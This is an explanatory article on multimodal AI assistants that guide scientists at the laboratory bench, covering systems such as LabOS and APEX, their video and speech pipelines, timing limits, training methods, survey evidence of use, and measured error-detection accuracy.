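# Multimodal AI assistants in scientific laboratories: benefits, failure modes and supervision

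## What is a multimodal laboratory assistant?

A multimodal laboratory assistant is an AI system that takes in text, images or video, and speech while a person does hands-on laboratory work, and answers in text, in speech or on a display. The person still does all the physical work, such as measuring liquids, opening tubes and pressing buttons, so the assistant helps only as far as that person can turn its answers into the right movements.

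In a typical case, a newcomer wearing gloves and holding a tube of bacteria stands at a centrifuge, a machine that spins tubes to separate their contents. Her written instructions give the force as a multiple of gravity, but the panel shows revolutions per minute. She points a phone camera at the panel and asks aloud which number to enter. The conversion depends on the radius of the rotor, which is hidden under the lid. The assistant might ask about the rotor, or it might give a speed common for that kind of machine, and a newcomer would have trouble telling whether that speed is right for hers.

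OpenAI (2024) described a similar scene when it announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory. A user unfamiliar with the equipment would show the setup to GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time, and ask questions about it instead of describing it in writing. OpenAI was still planning the experiment and had no results yet.

### Basic terms

A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle chemicals, cells or other physical samples. A protocol is the written steps, quantities and settings for a procedure there. (Some scientists also use the word for the record they write of what they actually did, which can confuse a reader of older papers.)

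A vision-language model (VLM) processes images or video together with text and answers in text. Speech recognition turns spoken words into text for the model, though some newer systems process audio directly.

Egocentric video is recorded from the wearer's own viewpoint, usually by a camera on the head or chest. It shows the hands and whatever they are holding, which is most of what matters at a bench. But *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) notes that the camera moves with the body, so fast motion and sudden changes of light can degrade the image. Much of the research on such video also concerns settings outside laboratories. Ego4D, one of the collections behind the field's growth, holds 3,670 hours of daily-life video from 931 wearers.

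Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners have but rarely write down, such as how hard to shake a tube. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a practical intelligence that people typically gain only through years of practice. Protocols mostly leave it out because their writers assume readers already have it, so an assistant that only reads the protocol aloud doesn't give a beginner this knowledge.

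### What bench work demands

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter can reread the answer, try it and undo it. People working at a laboratory bench can do much less of this, first because their hands are busy. In *Wearables in the Wet Lab*, Scholl, Wille and Van Laerhoven (2015) filmed researchers and students at work in three laboratories and found that they often needed both hands to handle instruments. To write a note, a person has to put down the pipette or flask, perhaps take off gloves, and walk to another bench. Many instead reconstruct the details from memory afterwards. Safety rules sometimes prohibit ordinary computers altogether.

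Sterility makes this harder. Gloves and clean surfaces protect the experimenter from the sample and the sample from everything else, and anything people bring in, including paper and cameras, has to withstand sterilisation or be wrapped. Tapping a phone with a gloved finger during a procedure can spread contamination in both directions, which is a large part of the case for using voice instead.

Timing also matters in laboratory work, where a late answer from an assistant can be as bad as a wrong one. Scholl and colleagues asked 22 people with no experience of biology experiments to extract DNA from an onion and a tomato. The protocol included ten minutes in a hot water bath and five in a cold one. The time people spent on each step varied widely, most critically on the steps for which the instructions set a time. Scholl and colleagues did not measure how this affected the DNA.

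Mistakes also tend to be permanent and are often invisible. R&D World, a trade magazine, contrasts the bench with regulatory writing, where a misplaced sentence is easy to see and correct. Ryan Kosai, chief technology officer of Potato, a company that makes AI software for scientists, told the magazine that being 95% correct about volumes can invalidate a whole experiment. The error may not show until much later. In Romero-Severson and colleagues' Los Alamos pilot, participants put a piece of foreign DNA into bacteria and left them overnight on plates where only the altered cells could grow. Someone who made a mistake on the first day found an empty plate the next morning and couldn't tell from it which step had gone wrong.

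### Four forms of assistant

People use "AI lab assistant" to mean several different things. The useful distinction between them is what information the system receives and when, because that limits which mistakes it can catch.

The simplest multimodal laboratory assistant is a chatbot that accepts photographs. The user takes a picture of a gel, a label or a control panel, uploads it and types a question. The photograph shows only the moment the user chose, so the system cannot detect a skipped step. A bigger problem for beginners is that the system relies on the user to suspect that something is worth photographing.

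A live voice-and-video chatbot lets the user work without typing. The camera on a phone or tablet sends a continuous picture, and the user talks and listens while working. In principle, this suits people wearing gloves. While designing their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that handled video, audio and text, but people generally found it distracting and relied on written instructions instead. This was an informal observation about one product, which has since had successors, but it suggests that adding video and audio doesn't necessarily make an assistant more helpful. A live chatbot of this kind also has no particular protocol to follow unless the user supplies one.

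Smart glasses can follow a written protocol as the wearer works. The software has the steps from the beginning and tries to match what the camera shows to the right one, which researchers call step alignment. It can then display the next instruction, or warn the wearer when an action looks wrong, without waiting for a question. The hardware is now fairly ordinary. *Pro²Assist* (2026), a research system for step-by-step tasks in general, runs on commercial glasses with a camera, a motion sensor, four speakers, a small projector for the display and a battery that lasts up to five hours. The glasses send their data over WiFi to a separate computer, which runs the models. The best-known example for the wet lab is LabOS, which Cong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present as an AI "co-scientist". Scientific American reports early pilot tests at Stanford and Princeton, and Stanford's licensing page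 lists its stage of development as "Lab Prototype".

The last form gives no advice during the work. Cameras, sometimes with microphones, record the procedure, and software or a person analyses the recording later. *FineBio*, for instance, is a collection of videos of people performing mock molecular biology experiments, filmed by five fixed cameras around the bench and one on the participant's head, all synchronised to within 30 milliseconds. Such recordings can document what somebody did, help to find where a failed experiment went wrong, or help train the other kinds of assistant. They cannot prevent a mistake as it happens. *FineBio* (2024) reports retaking a trial whenever the participant made an unrecoverable mistake or did the steps in the wrong order. That is sensible for a dataset of correct procedures, but it leaves out the errors that a beginner's assistant would most need to recognise.

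These systems differ from robotic or "self-driving" labs, where machines carry out the experiments, machine learning helps to choose the next one, and mobile robots may carry samples between stations. Some self-driving labs also have a conversational assistant. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes one that lets scientists create, submit and monitor protocols in ordinary language, and that feeds validation errors back to the language model for correction. Its instructions go to a machine, in a format that software can check before anything moves. An assistant at an ordinary bench instructs a person instead, without that check, and the person may mishear the instruction, lack the skill for it or get hurt carrying it out.

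### From wearable sensors to general models

The idea is older than the current models. Early projects built computers into the laboratory. Labscape gave scientists interactive flowcharts of their procedures, which they used through a touch tablet and a barcode scanner, and eLabBench replaced the workbench with a tabletop display and an overhead camera. Scholl and colleagues instead had users wear Google Glass and a motion sensor on the wrist. Glass displayed the protocol, and the wearer moved through it with spoken commands such as "next slide" and "mark as done". All 22 beginners finished, in 35 minutes on average, though several found the voice commands too slow and swiped the touchpad instead. Companies later began selling voice notebooks. LabTwin advertises that its product provides hands-free notes and protocol guidance for sterile work and work in the dark. Since 2024, general multimodal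 models have added an ability that all of these systems lacked, which is to discuss whatever the camera shows. *VisionClaw* (2026) describes a recent shift in smart glasses more broadly, towards systems that decide for themselves what to help with, based on the wearer's surroundings.

The 2015 system shows how much difference that last change made. Its guidance did not use the camera. Glass displayed each step until the wearer declared it finished, and could not detect whether she had done it, or done it properly. The researchers tested whether wrist movements could fill this gap by training a classifier to recognise actions such as pipetting, stirring and pouring. Its average F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed actions and false alarms, was 0.64 when it had trained on the same person's movements and 0.29 on a new person. It could barely detect waiting for a water bath,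 which involves no characteristic gesture. A general model needs no such training for each wearer and can discuss instruments its developers did not anticipate, though what it says about them may be wrong.

### Present use

The Pistoia Alliance, a not-for-profit group that promotes collaboration in life-science research, polled people at its London conference in spring 2026. According to its *London 2026 Conference Press Release* (2026), 54% said that teams working on regulatory submissions and reporting were seeing the greatest benefits from AI, while 21% named research analysis, 13% the automation of workflows and experiments, and 1% the wet lab.

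That 1% figure has been widely repeated. R&D World presents the poll as a survey of 300 industry leaders, but the release gives 300 as the conference attendance and does not state how many people answered. The four shares add up to 89%, which suggests that each respondent picked a single area. If so, a person who found AI fairly useful at the bench and very useful for reports would have counted only under reports. The poll would then show that almost nobody in that audience ranks the wet lab first, which is a weaker finding than the release's headline that just 1% see value there at all. In *Pistoia Alliance on why 69% of life sciences firms can't measure AI's impact* (Buntz, 2026), Christian Baber, the Alliance's chief portfolio officer, offers one explanation: scientists do not want to give up control completely, and the clearest gains so far come from searching and writing, which language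 models do best.

For *The Rise of the AI Lab Notebook (AILN)* (2026), Sapio Sciences surveyed 150 professionals in the United States and Europe who personally do laboratory work. In the survey, conducted in November 2025, 77% used public generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Of all respondents, 45% used accounts they had created themselves (about 58% of those using public tools) and 32% used company logins. Only 27% said the tools met their scientific needs very well, while 55% chose "somewhat well" and 15% called them poorly suited.

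Sapio sells an electronic laboratory notebook with built-in AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding that scientists are unhappy with their notebooks and with public chatbots. Buntz (2026), in *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools*, compares the survey's figure for personal accounts with a similar one from the security company Netskope, which found that 47% of people who used generative AI at work did so through personal accounts.

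A newer survey had similar results to both. Cenevo (2026), another vendor of laboratory software, questioned 113 life-science professionals in January 2026. More than 60% of laboratories were exploring or piloting AI and 57% used it for data analysis, but only 5% had AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, in regular production. So organisations that run wet labs certainly use AI, but they seem to use it mostly for office work rather than at the bench.

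None of these surveys measured how many people talk to an assistant while a camera films their hands. In announcing its results, Sapio Sciences said that 78% of respondents wanted voice interaction in their notebooks. Interest in hardware is less clear. An earlier survey of more than 200 experts by the Pistoia Alliance (2025) found that enthusiasm for wearables was cooling, even as more than three quarters of laboratories expected to use AI within two years. If many scientists already use personal accounts, the first assistant a newcomer uses is probably a chatbot on her own phone that her employer did not choose and that has never been given the laboratory's protocol.

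## How does an assistant turn video and speech into guidance at the bench?

Phone chatbots and smart glasses turn video and speech into guidance in roughly the same stages. The device captures video and audio. Software transcribes the speech and selects some of the video frames, and a vision-language model encodes those frames as numbers. If the model has a protocol, it matches the frames to a step and compares what the person did with what that step requires. A display or loudspeaker then delivers the result. Every stage loses some information, which later stages can at best infer.

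In the 2025 version of LabOS that Cong and colleagues describe, the glasses stream video and audio to a server in the laboratory or the cloud. The server receives the video in segments of about 5 to 10 seconds, passes them to the model at 4 frames per second and sends a structured reply back to the glasses. According to NVIDIA's *Hands Free, AIs Forward*, the company Rana is introducing a newer version that runs on NVIDIA software and works with glasses from Meta, Rokid and VITURE. NVIDIA gives no timing figures for this version, so calculations still have to use the 2025 numbers.

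### What text, video and speech each add

The LabOS team has released a small version of its model. The accompanying page, Cong Lab's *LabOS-VLM-7B*, includes a sample protocol in which a scientist grows human cells in a dish, mixes several pieces of DNA in a sterile tube, adds a reagent that helps DNA enter cells, and leaves the mixture at room temperature for 15 minutes.

Suppose she picks up the tube after ten minutes. The written protocol gives the intended step; without it, the model could describe the tube but would have no particular reason to treat ten minutes as too short. The video shows what happened, including when the tube went into the rack. Neither would show that she had started the reaction before putting on the glasses, or that she was deliberately following a newer version of the protocol with a shorter wait. If she says so, a system that takes speech can avoid a false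 alarm.

Speech also lets people ask questions as they come up. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of how scientists would like AI to help with physical tasks, one participant wished he could ask questions without stopping to go to a computer. But what people say can be wrong. A beginner who says she has added the buffer may have added it to the wrong tube, so that her words conflict with the video. A system needs a rule for such conflicts, and with a beginner the safest is probably to stop and ask her.

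### From the bench to the model

Information is first lost at the camera, which records only what the wearer faces. In close work, her hand often covers the tube. Two clear liquids look alike on video, and video does not directly measure temperature or weight. A head-worn camera would also miss an open incubator door in the equipment room while the wearer worked elsewhere. Another participant in *Beyond the Desk* imagined a laboratory-wide system that would notice the door and sound an alert in the room where she was working.

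Glasses cannot host large models (Li and Yao, 2026, *OpenGlass*), so they have to send their video elsewhere for analysis. *OpenGlass* is mainly for blind and low-vision users, but the same constraint applies in the lab. The glasses in LabOS weigh less than 85 grams and run for two hours or more with the help of a battery that the wearer carries separately. They are light enough to wear where people already wear goggles, though a long protocol could outlast the battery.

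Most systems then convert speech to text. NVIDIA's developer guide, *Building AI Agents for AR Glasses and XR Devices*, describes a simple system in which one model transcribes the question, a vision-language model analyses the latest camera frame, and the reply comes back as text and synthesised voice. Transcription involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. NVIDIA reports that one of its speech models gets 8.53% of words wrong with a delay of 80 milliseconds and 7.16% wrong with a delay of 1.1 seconds. These are the vendor's own averages, and error rates could well be higher in a laboratory with noisy equipment and unusual reagent names. A transcript also omits sounds that are not words, so a model that receives only the transcript cannot detect the rattle of an unbalanced centrifuge.

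Some designs run the vision-language model only when the user speaks. In an earlier NVIDIA tutorial for a virtual-reality assistant, the software splits audio and video into clips at regular intervals, transcribes the audio, and sends the model each clip that contains speech, along with its transcript. This saves a lot of computing, but the assistant can't catch a mistake that the user doesn't suspect. LabOS instead runs its model every 5 to 10 seconds, whether or not the wearer has spoken.

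Frame sampling then discards more information. An ordinary camera records about 30 frames per second, so sampling at 4 frames per second reduces a ten-second segment from 300 frames to 40. This is fine for many purposes, since a person holding a flask looks much the same a quarter of a second later. A system that uses only the latest frame loses much more. It might read a control panel correctly, but it cannot tell from a single frame of a hand holding a tube over a centrifuge whether the tube is going in or coming out.

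The vision encoder then divides each remaining frame into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers, called tokens, that the language model can process together with the words. The number of tokens limits the detail. Cong Lab gives a maximum length of 4,096 tokens for each training example of the released model, including the protocol and the answer. If a segment contained 40 frames, each frame could have at most about 100 tokens on average, roughly a ten-by-ten grid. This is only a rough illustration, because the page does not give the frame rate used in training. Each cell holds a long list of numbers, so the encoder preserves far more than a picture of 100 dots would. But the fine marks on a pipette might occupy a small part of one cell, and whether the encoder preserves them depends on what it learned in training.

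### Finding the step and checking it

Step alignment is difficult because different steps can look alike. In the sample protocol, mixing the DNA and adding the reagent both involve a gloved hand putting a small amount of liquid into a small tube. To identify the current step, the released LabOS model therefore receives the video along with a prompt containing the numbered steps, the step the user was last on and a history of the earlier ones. If the history shows that the user has already mixed the DNA, the next small addition is more likely to be the reagent.

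This makes the model's earlier answers part of its evidence. If it wrongly records a step as complete, the next prompt starts from the wrong step, and the display may show the user an instruction to move on. The same prompt includes an instruction to report errors only when the video or the recorded history supports them. This is a sensible guard against false alarms, but it means that a mistake made between two frames goes unreported.

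Once the system has identified the step, it can compare what the researcher does with the written instructions. In Cong and colleagues' own videos, experts labelled several kinds of error, including breaches of sterile technique, mismatched steps and deviations in timing. These errors require very different evidence. To detect a short incubation, the system needs only a clock and the correct starting time. A breach of sterile technique may be visible only for an instant, and the written step often omits the rule being broken, such as not touching the rim of the tube.

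Instructions such as "mix gently" are also hard to compare with a video because they give no threshold. Cong and colleagues try to address this by recording experienced researchers and using the recordings to coach others. The recordings give the system an example of gentle mixing, but someone still has to determine how much a beginner's mixing can differ from the example before it affects the cells.

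The server replies in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can parse. The app on the glasses turns the relevant fields into sound and text on the display. Reading named fields is more dependable than searching free text for a warning, and it lets LabOS log everything with a time stamp. But a short message leaves out most of the reasons behind it, and without a field for uncertainty, a guess looks the same to the wearer as a confident judgement.

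Designers can also hide some of the delay. In one of NVIDIA's demonstrations, a small model quickly acknowledges the request while a larger one works on the answer. The user knows that the system received her request, but the answer arrives no sooner.

### How the LabOS model was trained

Cong and colleagues found that general models did badly on laboratory video, especially at finding errors. They therefore further trained an existing open model, Qwen-VL, on three collections. One was *FineBio*, which contains mock molecular biology experiments, and another came from JoVE, a journal that publishes laboratory methods as videos. To make the third, the team had seven researchers wear cameras during more than 200 sessions of real laboratory work, most lasting 2 to 10 minutes. Five experts marked the steps and errors. The team trained on 80% of the material and divided the rest equally between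 validation and a final test.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning. The model receives a video, a question and a correct written answer, and training adjusts it to make that answer more likely. The team used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, so it needs much less computing power.

Reinforcement learning followed, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Here the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a set of rules scores each one. The rules in LabOS reward correct procedure, compliance with safety practice and an expert level of detail. GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group. In the standard version, an answer with score $r_i$ gets the advantage

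$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four answers score 2, 5, 5 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.1. The best answer gets about +1.4, the worst gets −1.4, and the two in the middle get zero.

This method lets the model discover a better answer than the one it would have imitated, as long as the rules score that answer higher. But if all four answers overlook the same contaminated pipette tip and get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. A rule that rewards safety and detail may also reward an answer that merely sounds careful. Cong and colleagues name their criteria but do not give the rules, so it is hard to judge how well they avoided rewarding such answers.

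The public model was trained differently from the one in the paper. Cong Lab lists only supervised fine-tuning on *FineBio* and JoVE, with the team's own videos kept for validation. Both training collections mainly show people doing things correctly, and Cong Lab's page does not explain where the examples of errors came from. The vision encoder was also frozen during training, so training could change how the language model uses visual information but not what the encoder extracts from the picture. If the encoder loses the difference between two similar tubes, the language model doesn't receive it. The paper's results, including the largest model's accuracy of above 90% in detecting errors, therefore don't automatically apply to the small public model. Cong Lab requires human review of any wet-lab work that uses it.

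### Can a warning arrive before the mistake?

Scientific American describes a hypothetical scene in which someone wearing LabOS reaches for the wrong tube. The display flashes, and the system explains how to get back on track before the wearer makes the mistake. A Korean citizen-journalism article in OhmyNews, *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* ("The age of genius is over and the age of AI equipment is coming"), claims that LabOS also warns immediately when a pipette tip touches the bench. The figures in the LabOS paper let readers check how plausible these claims are.

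Take the pipette tip first, and suppose that it touches the bench for 0.1 seconds. At 4 frames per second, the model receives a picture every 0.25 seconds. If the touch is equally likely to begin at any point between two pictures, the chance that one of them catches it is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.25} = 0.4$$

or 40%. In the other 60% of cases, nothing in the model's input shows the tip on the bench. Even the 40% is optimistic, because it assumes a sharp picture with the tip in view. The model must also recognise contact from a single frame, in which a tip touching the bench and a tip a millimetre above it look almost the same. If it managed that half of the time, it would detect about one touch in five.

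Any event that lasts at least 0.25 seconds will appear in at least one frame, so for slower actions the sampling rate matters much less than the delay. The model receives each segment only after it has ended. With ten-second segments, the delay before analysis begins ranges from ten seconds for an event at the start to almost zero for one at the end, an average of five seconds. With five-second segments, the average is 2.5 seconds.

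Sending the video, running the model and returning the reply add further delay. Cong and colleagues do not report how long these steps take. Li and Yao write that cloud assistants can suffer network delays of several seconds, so three seconds in total seems a reasonable guess for illustration, though a fast server in the same building might do better. With ten-second segments, a warning would arrive 3 to 13 seconds after the event, or 8 seconds on average.

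Reaching for the wrong tube takes about a second, so the display could not flash during the reach. The mistake that matters is adding the tube's contents to the experiment. If the user does that five seconds after picking up the tube, a warning arrives in time only if they picked it up in the last two seconds of a segment. The chance of that is 20% with ten-second segments and 40% with five-second ones, even if the model never misidentifies a tube. A slow beginner who stops to read the label and takes 15 seconds would get every warning in time.

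The claim holds best for slow steps. During a 15-minute incubation, the software can count down and tell the user to wait well before she picks up the tube. The claim also holds well for a wrong machine setting, because the number stays on the panel until she presses start. It hardly holds when a brief touch contaminates a tip, because she may already have put the tip into a bottle of reagent when the warning arrives thirteen seconds later. The warning would then be too late to prevent the contamination, but it would still be useful, since throwing away a bottle is better than discovering the problem after a week.

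Engineers could sample ten frames per second, which would put every 0.1-second touch into at least one frame. The server could also analyse the last ten seconds of video every two seconds, which would reduce the longest wait from ten seconds to two but require processing each frame five times. A separate, faster program could detect a few specific events. Cong and colleagues demonstrate software that tracks a hand and a pipette in three dimensions, but they do not describe using it to trigger warnings. Wareable's *Nvidia-powered safety eyewear streams live first-person video to automate enterprise workflows* seems to come closer to describing what such a system can do. It reports that VITURE's Helix glasses, which run on the same NVIDIA software, issue a spoken correction if the worker misses a step, so the correction comes after the omission.

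### APEX: dividing the work between four agents

Harvard's APEX handles the middle of the chain differently. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, built it for a microfabrication cleanroom, where people make tiny devices on silicon wafers. Cleanroom work differs from the usual wet-lab work but shares many of its features, including long procedures, hidden mistakes and a lot of tacit knowledge.

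The user wears mixed-reality goggles, which show her the room through cameras and overlay instructions on the picture. The goggles also track her hands and eyes and locate her on a three-dimensional map of the laboratory, which gives the system some evidence of which instrument she is attending to. Lin and colleagues report a delay of 32 milliseconds, but this is the time the goggles take to show the wearer her surroundings, not the time the AI takes to respond.

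LabOS relies on a model with special training for laboratory video. APEX instead uses general models from Google's Gemini family, without retraining, and divides the task among four "agents", each a model with its own instructions and examples:

- The Planning agent turns the user's goal into written procedures before she enters the cleanroom. It also sets how many recent frames the system should remember and how often it should update its estimate of the current step, since some procedures move faster than others.
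- The Context agent describes each frame: the equipment, the surroundings and what the user's hands are doing. Its instructions forbid it to infer her intentions. A picture of someone holding a wafer at the door of a machine could show her inserting it or taking it out, and the system postpones that question until it has established the step.
- The Step-tracking agent uses the recent descriptions and a longer record of the procedure to work out the current step. It first looks for evidence of three actions that would complete the previous step, and it stays on that step if the evidence is insufficient. Its output is the three most likely steps with a confidence value for each.
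- The Analysis agent compares the user's actions with the expected ones, reports errors, suggests what to do next and writes the longer record.

Checking for completion makes it less likely that one misleading image will cause the system to jump ahead. But if the user's hand hides one of the three actions, APEX may stay on a step that she has finished. Information can also be lost because the work is divided among agents. Lin and colleagues describe the later agents as working largely from the Context agent's descriptions, so a reading that those descriptions omit may be unavailable to the agent that looks for errors.

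The team removed parts of the system and measured how often it identified the right step. The full system was 41% more accurate than a version with only the Planning and Context agents, 28% more accurate than one without the longer record, and 10% more accurate than one without the memory of recent frames. The tests covered three procedures and used small numbers of frames, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that knowing what happened several minutes ago helps more than a few extra seconds of context.

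Lin and colleagues also report that APEX tracked steps 51% more accurately than general models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano. This result is weaker than it sounds because the general models received only a single frame and the list of steps, without the history that APEX had. They were also small or have since been superseded. The comparison mostly confirms that single pictures are a poor basis for tracking a procedure, and it doesn't show how a current model would do with the same history.

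The error tests fit the timing calculation well. The team staged four mistakes in reactive-ion etching, a process that uses charged gas to remove material from a wafer: opening the chamber too early, entering the wrong settings, starting before the setup was complete and stopping too soon. APEX identified the situation correctly 96% of the time on average. In one example, the procedure required 50 watts for 30 seconds, the user entered 100 watts for 10 seconds, and APEX told her that the settings were wrong. A warning at that point can prevent damage, because the wrong settings do no harm until somebody starts the machine. A warning about stopping too soon can only come after the mistake. The tests did not include a momentary error, such as a pipette tip touching a bench for a tenth of a second.

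APEX has the same delay problem. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that running the models in the cloud slows the system and makes its data less secure, and they would like to run them on the goggles eventually. For now, the Step-tracking agent reduces the wait by going ahead once the recent frames are ready, even if the longer record is slightly out of date. The goggles can also read an instrument only while the user is looking at it, so she has to keep interrupting her work to check the panels for the system. The team proposes connecting the instruments to the same network so that they report their settings directly.

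## What does it offer trained scientists?

Trained scientists already know most of their procedures, so they need step-by-step instructions less than newcomers do. An assistant could still let them look things up without taking off their gloves, record what they did, and help them teach their skills to colleagues. The evidence for these benefits comes mainly from one set of interviews, one test in a single laboratory and the early work of a start-up. Most of it is about what scientists want or what software can detect, with very little on whether their experiments go better.

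### Hands-free instructions and notes

For *Beyond the Desk*, Irene Hou and her colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, interviewed 12 people who do hands-on scientific work. They included neuroscientists who operate on rodents, researchers who make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion, and one cell biologist. Most interviews took place where the participants worked, and each participant sketched an ideal assistant. All 12 had heard of AI tools, but those who used them did so mostly at a desk, for programming, planning or writing.

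Their accounts show why hands-free help appeals to scientists. The cell biologist carries a laminated copy of her protocol from room to room with reagents, and sometimes cells, on her gloves, and sprays the sheet clean at the end of the day. The sheet needs no battery and survives disinfectant, so an assistant has to offer something more, such as answering questions or taking notes while she works. Note-taking may be the bigger gain. A robotics student said that nobody likes to write documentation during the work, and that people later forget parts of it.

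One participant, who studies primates in remote places, had already used a voice assistant for physical work. While building an apparatus, he asked ChatGPT which tool and blade would cut acrylic. This was useful to him because he isn't a trained carpenter, so his experience is weak evidence about how well an assistant helps scientists in their own speciality.

Scientists often can't use hands-free help in the places where they most want it. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks because of contamination. A neuroscientist keeps phones and laptops out of his experiment room because Wi-Fi may interfere with the signals from his electrodes, and smart glasses that stream video over Wi-Fi would pose the same risk. Speech can also disturb animals. Three participants who worried about sound preferred text on a wall-mounted screen, which still leaves the hands free.

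Hou and her colleagues group these restrictions as one of three barriers to using AI for physical work. Another is the cost of a mistake. One neuroscientist described six months of acquiring and training rats, three months of building implants by hand, and surgery that can last eight to sixteen hours. He asked how much time AI would save him compared with how much it would cost him if it was wrong. If an answer saves $t$ hours, and a wrong answer that ruins the experiment costs $L$ hours and occurs with probability $p$, asking is worthwhile on average only if

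$$t > pL$$

Suppose each answer from the assistant saves a scientist half an hour, but he loses 500 hours of work if an answer leads him to kill a rat. The assistant would save him time overall only if fewer than one answer in 1,000 had that result. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a scientist might use a chatbot to debug code and refuse to consult it during surgery.

The remaining barrier is tacit knowledge. A robotics student couldn't describe her robot's movements to ChatGPT well enough to get useful advice. The cell biologist said that AI could help with small pieces of an experiment but couldn't plan a whole one, because it didn't know how her work moved between rooms. Cameras might help with both problems, but they wouldn't convey how a tool feels in the hand.

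The participants' sketches fall into five groups:

- A keeper of the laboratory's knowledge, which would write up work from video and warn people about a mistake that a colleague had made at the same step.
- A monitor for tasks in several rooms, which would keep track of timers, equipment and the next step.
- A monitor for the scientist's own condition, which might warn him before he enters the experiment room that his heart rate has been unusually high for two days.
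- A mobile scout for fieldwork, such as a drone that finds animals.
- A helper for physical chores, ranging from live advice on unfamiliar manual work to a robot that lifts heavy glass panels.

Most participants wanted the assistant to stay in the background and leave the science to them. Eight of the 12 leaned towards getting help only when they asked for it. Six, including two of those eight, favoured also having the assistant interrupt if a mistake was imminent. A materials scientist wanted it to flash a light, and said that being told aloud that she had missed something "would drive me nuts".

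These wishes conflict somewhat, because an assistant that waits for a question can't catch a lapse the scientist hasn't noticed. One participant suggested letting users choose how serious a problem must be before the system interrupts. That works only if the system can distinguish serious problems from harmless ones and rarely raises false alarms.

The study's sample was small and leaned towards people early in their careers and probably towards people open to AI. The interviewers also showed participants an example of ChatGPT interpreting a photograph, which may have steered some towards designs with cameras. Nobody built or tried the designs, so the interviews are good evidence of demand but can't show that hands-free help saves time or prevents mistakes.

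### Automatic records of what was done

Scientists often write up their work late. In *Electronic Lab Notebooks Are Failing Researchers. Could AI Tools Help?*, Mukhopadhyay quotes an immunologist who keeps paper notes at the bench and scans them into the official notebook later. The immunologist said many scientists end up weeks behind. The article also reports that 65% of respondents in the Sapio Sciences survey had repeated experiments because they could not find or reuse earlier results. A camera could help with late notes, but an old result would be even harder to find in a thousand hours of video than in a notebook, so software has to turn the recording into something people can search.

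*Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) reports the most informative test of what these assistants offer trained scientists. Skowronek and Mann work at the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry in Germany, and Nawalgaria works at Google, whose Gemini 2.5 models run the system. Proteomics is the large-scale study of proteins, usually with mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by their mass. A scientist types a request into a chat window, and a main agent passes it to one of several specialised agents. The Lab Note agent, for example, compares a video of the scientist's work with a reference protocol and writes a note that flags any departures.

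To test the agent, the team recorded a scientist making 70 deliberate mistakes in 28 experiments with 421 steps in total. They compared the agent's notes with notes that people had written from the same videos. The agent found 74% of the mistakes (its recall), and 41% of its flags were right (its precision). Of all its judgements, 77% were correct (its accuracy).

The agent found about 52 of the 70 mistakes and missed 18. Its precision was 0.41, so it must have raised about 126 flags in total, of which 74 were false. In an average experiment of 15 steps, the scientist would get four or five flags, and two or three of them would be wrong.

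The accuracy of 0.77 is less impressive than it looks. If each mistake affected one step, 351 of the 421 steps were correct, so a program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.83 (351/421) without catching a single mistake. When most steps are correct, recall and precision are better measures than accuracy.

Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the scientist in the test made a mistake in about one step in six. If a trained scientist made a mistake in one step in 50, she would make 20 in 1,000 steps, and the agent would find about 15 of them. But the agent wrongly flagged about 21% of the correct steps in the test. At that rate it would also raise more than 200 false alarms, so only about one flag in 15 would be right.

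Skowronek and colleagues argue that a false alarm is better than a missed mistake. This is reasonable for a note that somebody reviews later, since checking four or five flags takes only a few minutes. It would be much less reasonable for live warnings, and most of the people Hou interviewed would probably switch such a system off. The agent was tested on finished recordings. Each note took just over two minutes and cost less than a dollar to produce, which is cheap for documentation but far too slow to stop a mistake as it happens.

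The agent's performance also depended heavily on the type of mistake. It found 91% of omitted steps, 53% of errors in how the scientist carried out a step, and 38% of changes in the order of steps. It examined only one video frame per second, a quarter of the rate that LabOS uses, so it could miss actions as quick as a mouse click. Fast actions accounted for most of the false alarms, presumably because an action between two frames looks like an omission. The 91% may therefore overstate the agent's ability to detect omissions, since a system that tends to report actions as missing will catch most of those that really are missing.

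The October 2025 preprint *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing laboratory practice* already acknowledged that domain-specific and spatial recognition needed improvement. The agent was good at recognising common equipment and reading text on screens. It had trouble telling similar-looking pieces of proteomics equipment apart and identifying which well, or small compartment, of a plate the scientist was using. The second weakness is serious for a record because a note with the right volume but the wrong well attaches the result to the wrong sample, and someone reading it a month later would see nothing odd in it. The agent also occasionally described events that had not happened.

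Newer models may well do better, and the team saw an improvement when it upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro during development. But the team developed the agent's prompts in the same laboratory where it tested them, so performance could drop in a laboratory with different instruments and habits. The team says this should be investigated next.

Records can also help decide whether an instrument is ready. When a scientist asks whether she can use a mass spectrometer, the system compares the instrument's latest quality-control measurements with past ones and with what experts decided then. It makes a recommendation, records what she does next and supplies the protocol for it. This preserves reasoning that people seldom write down, although it could also preserve an expert's bad habit. The article gives no accuracy figure for these recommendations, so they are better regarded as a demonstration for now.

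### Passing on tacit knowledge

New members of a laboratory usually learn a procedure from a written protocol and a colleague who shows them how to do it. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* (2019) notes that protocols passed on without practical guidance cause more trouble, partly because readers can interpret the wording differently. The laboratory usually loses that guidance when the colleague leaves.

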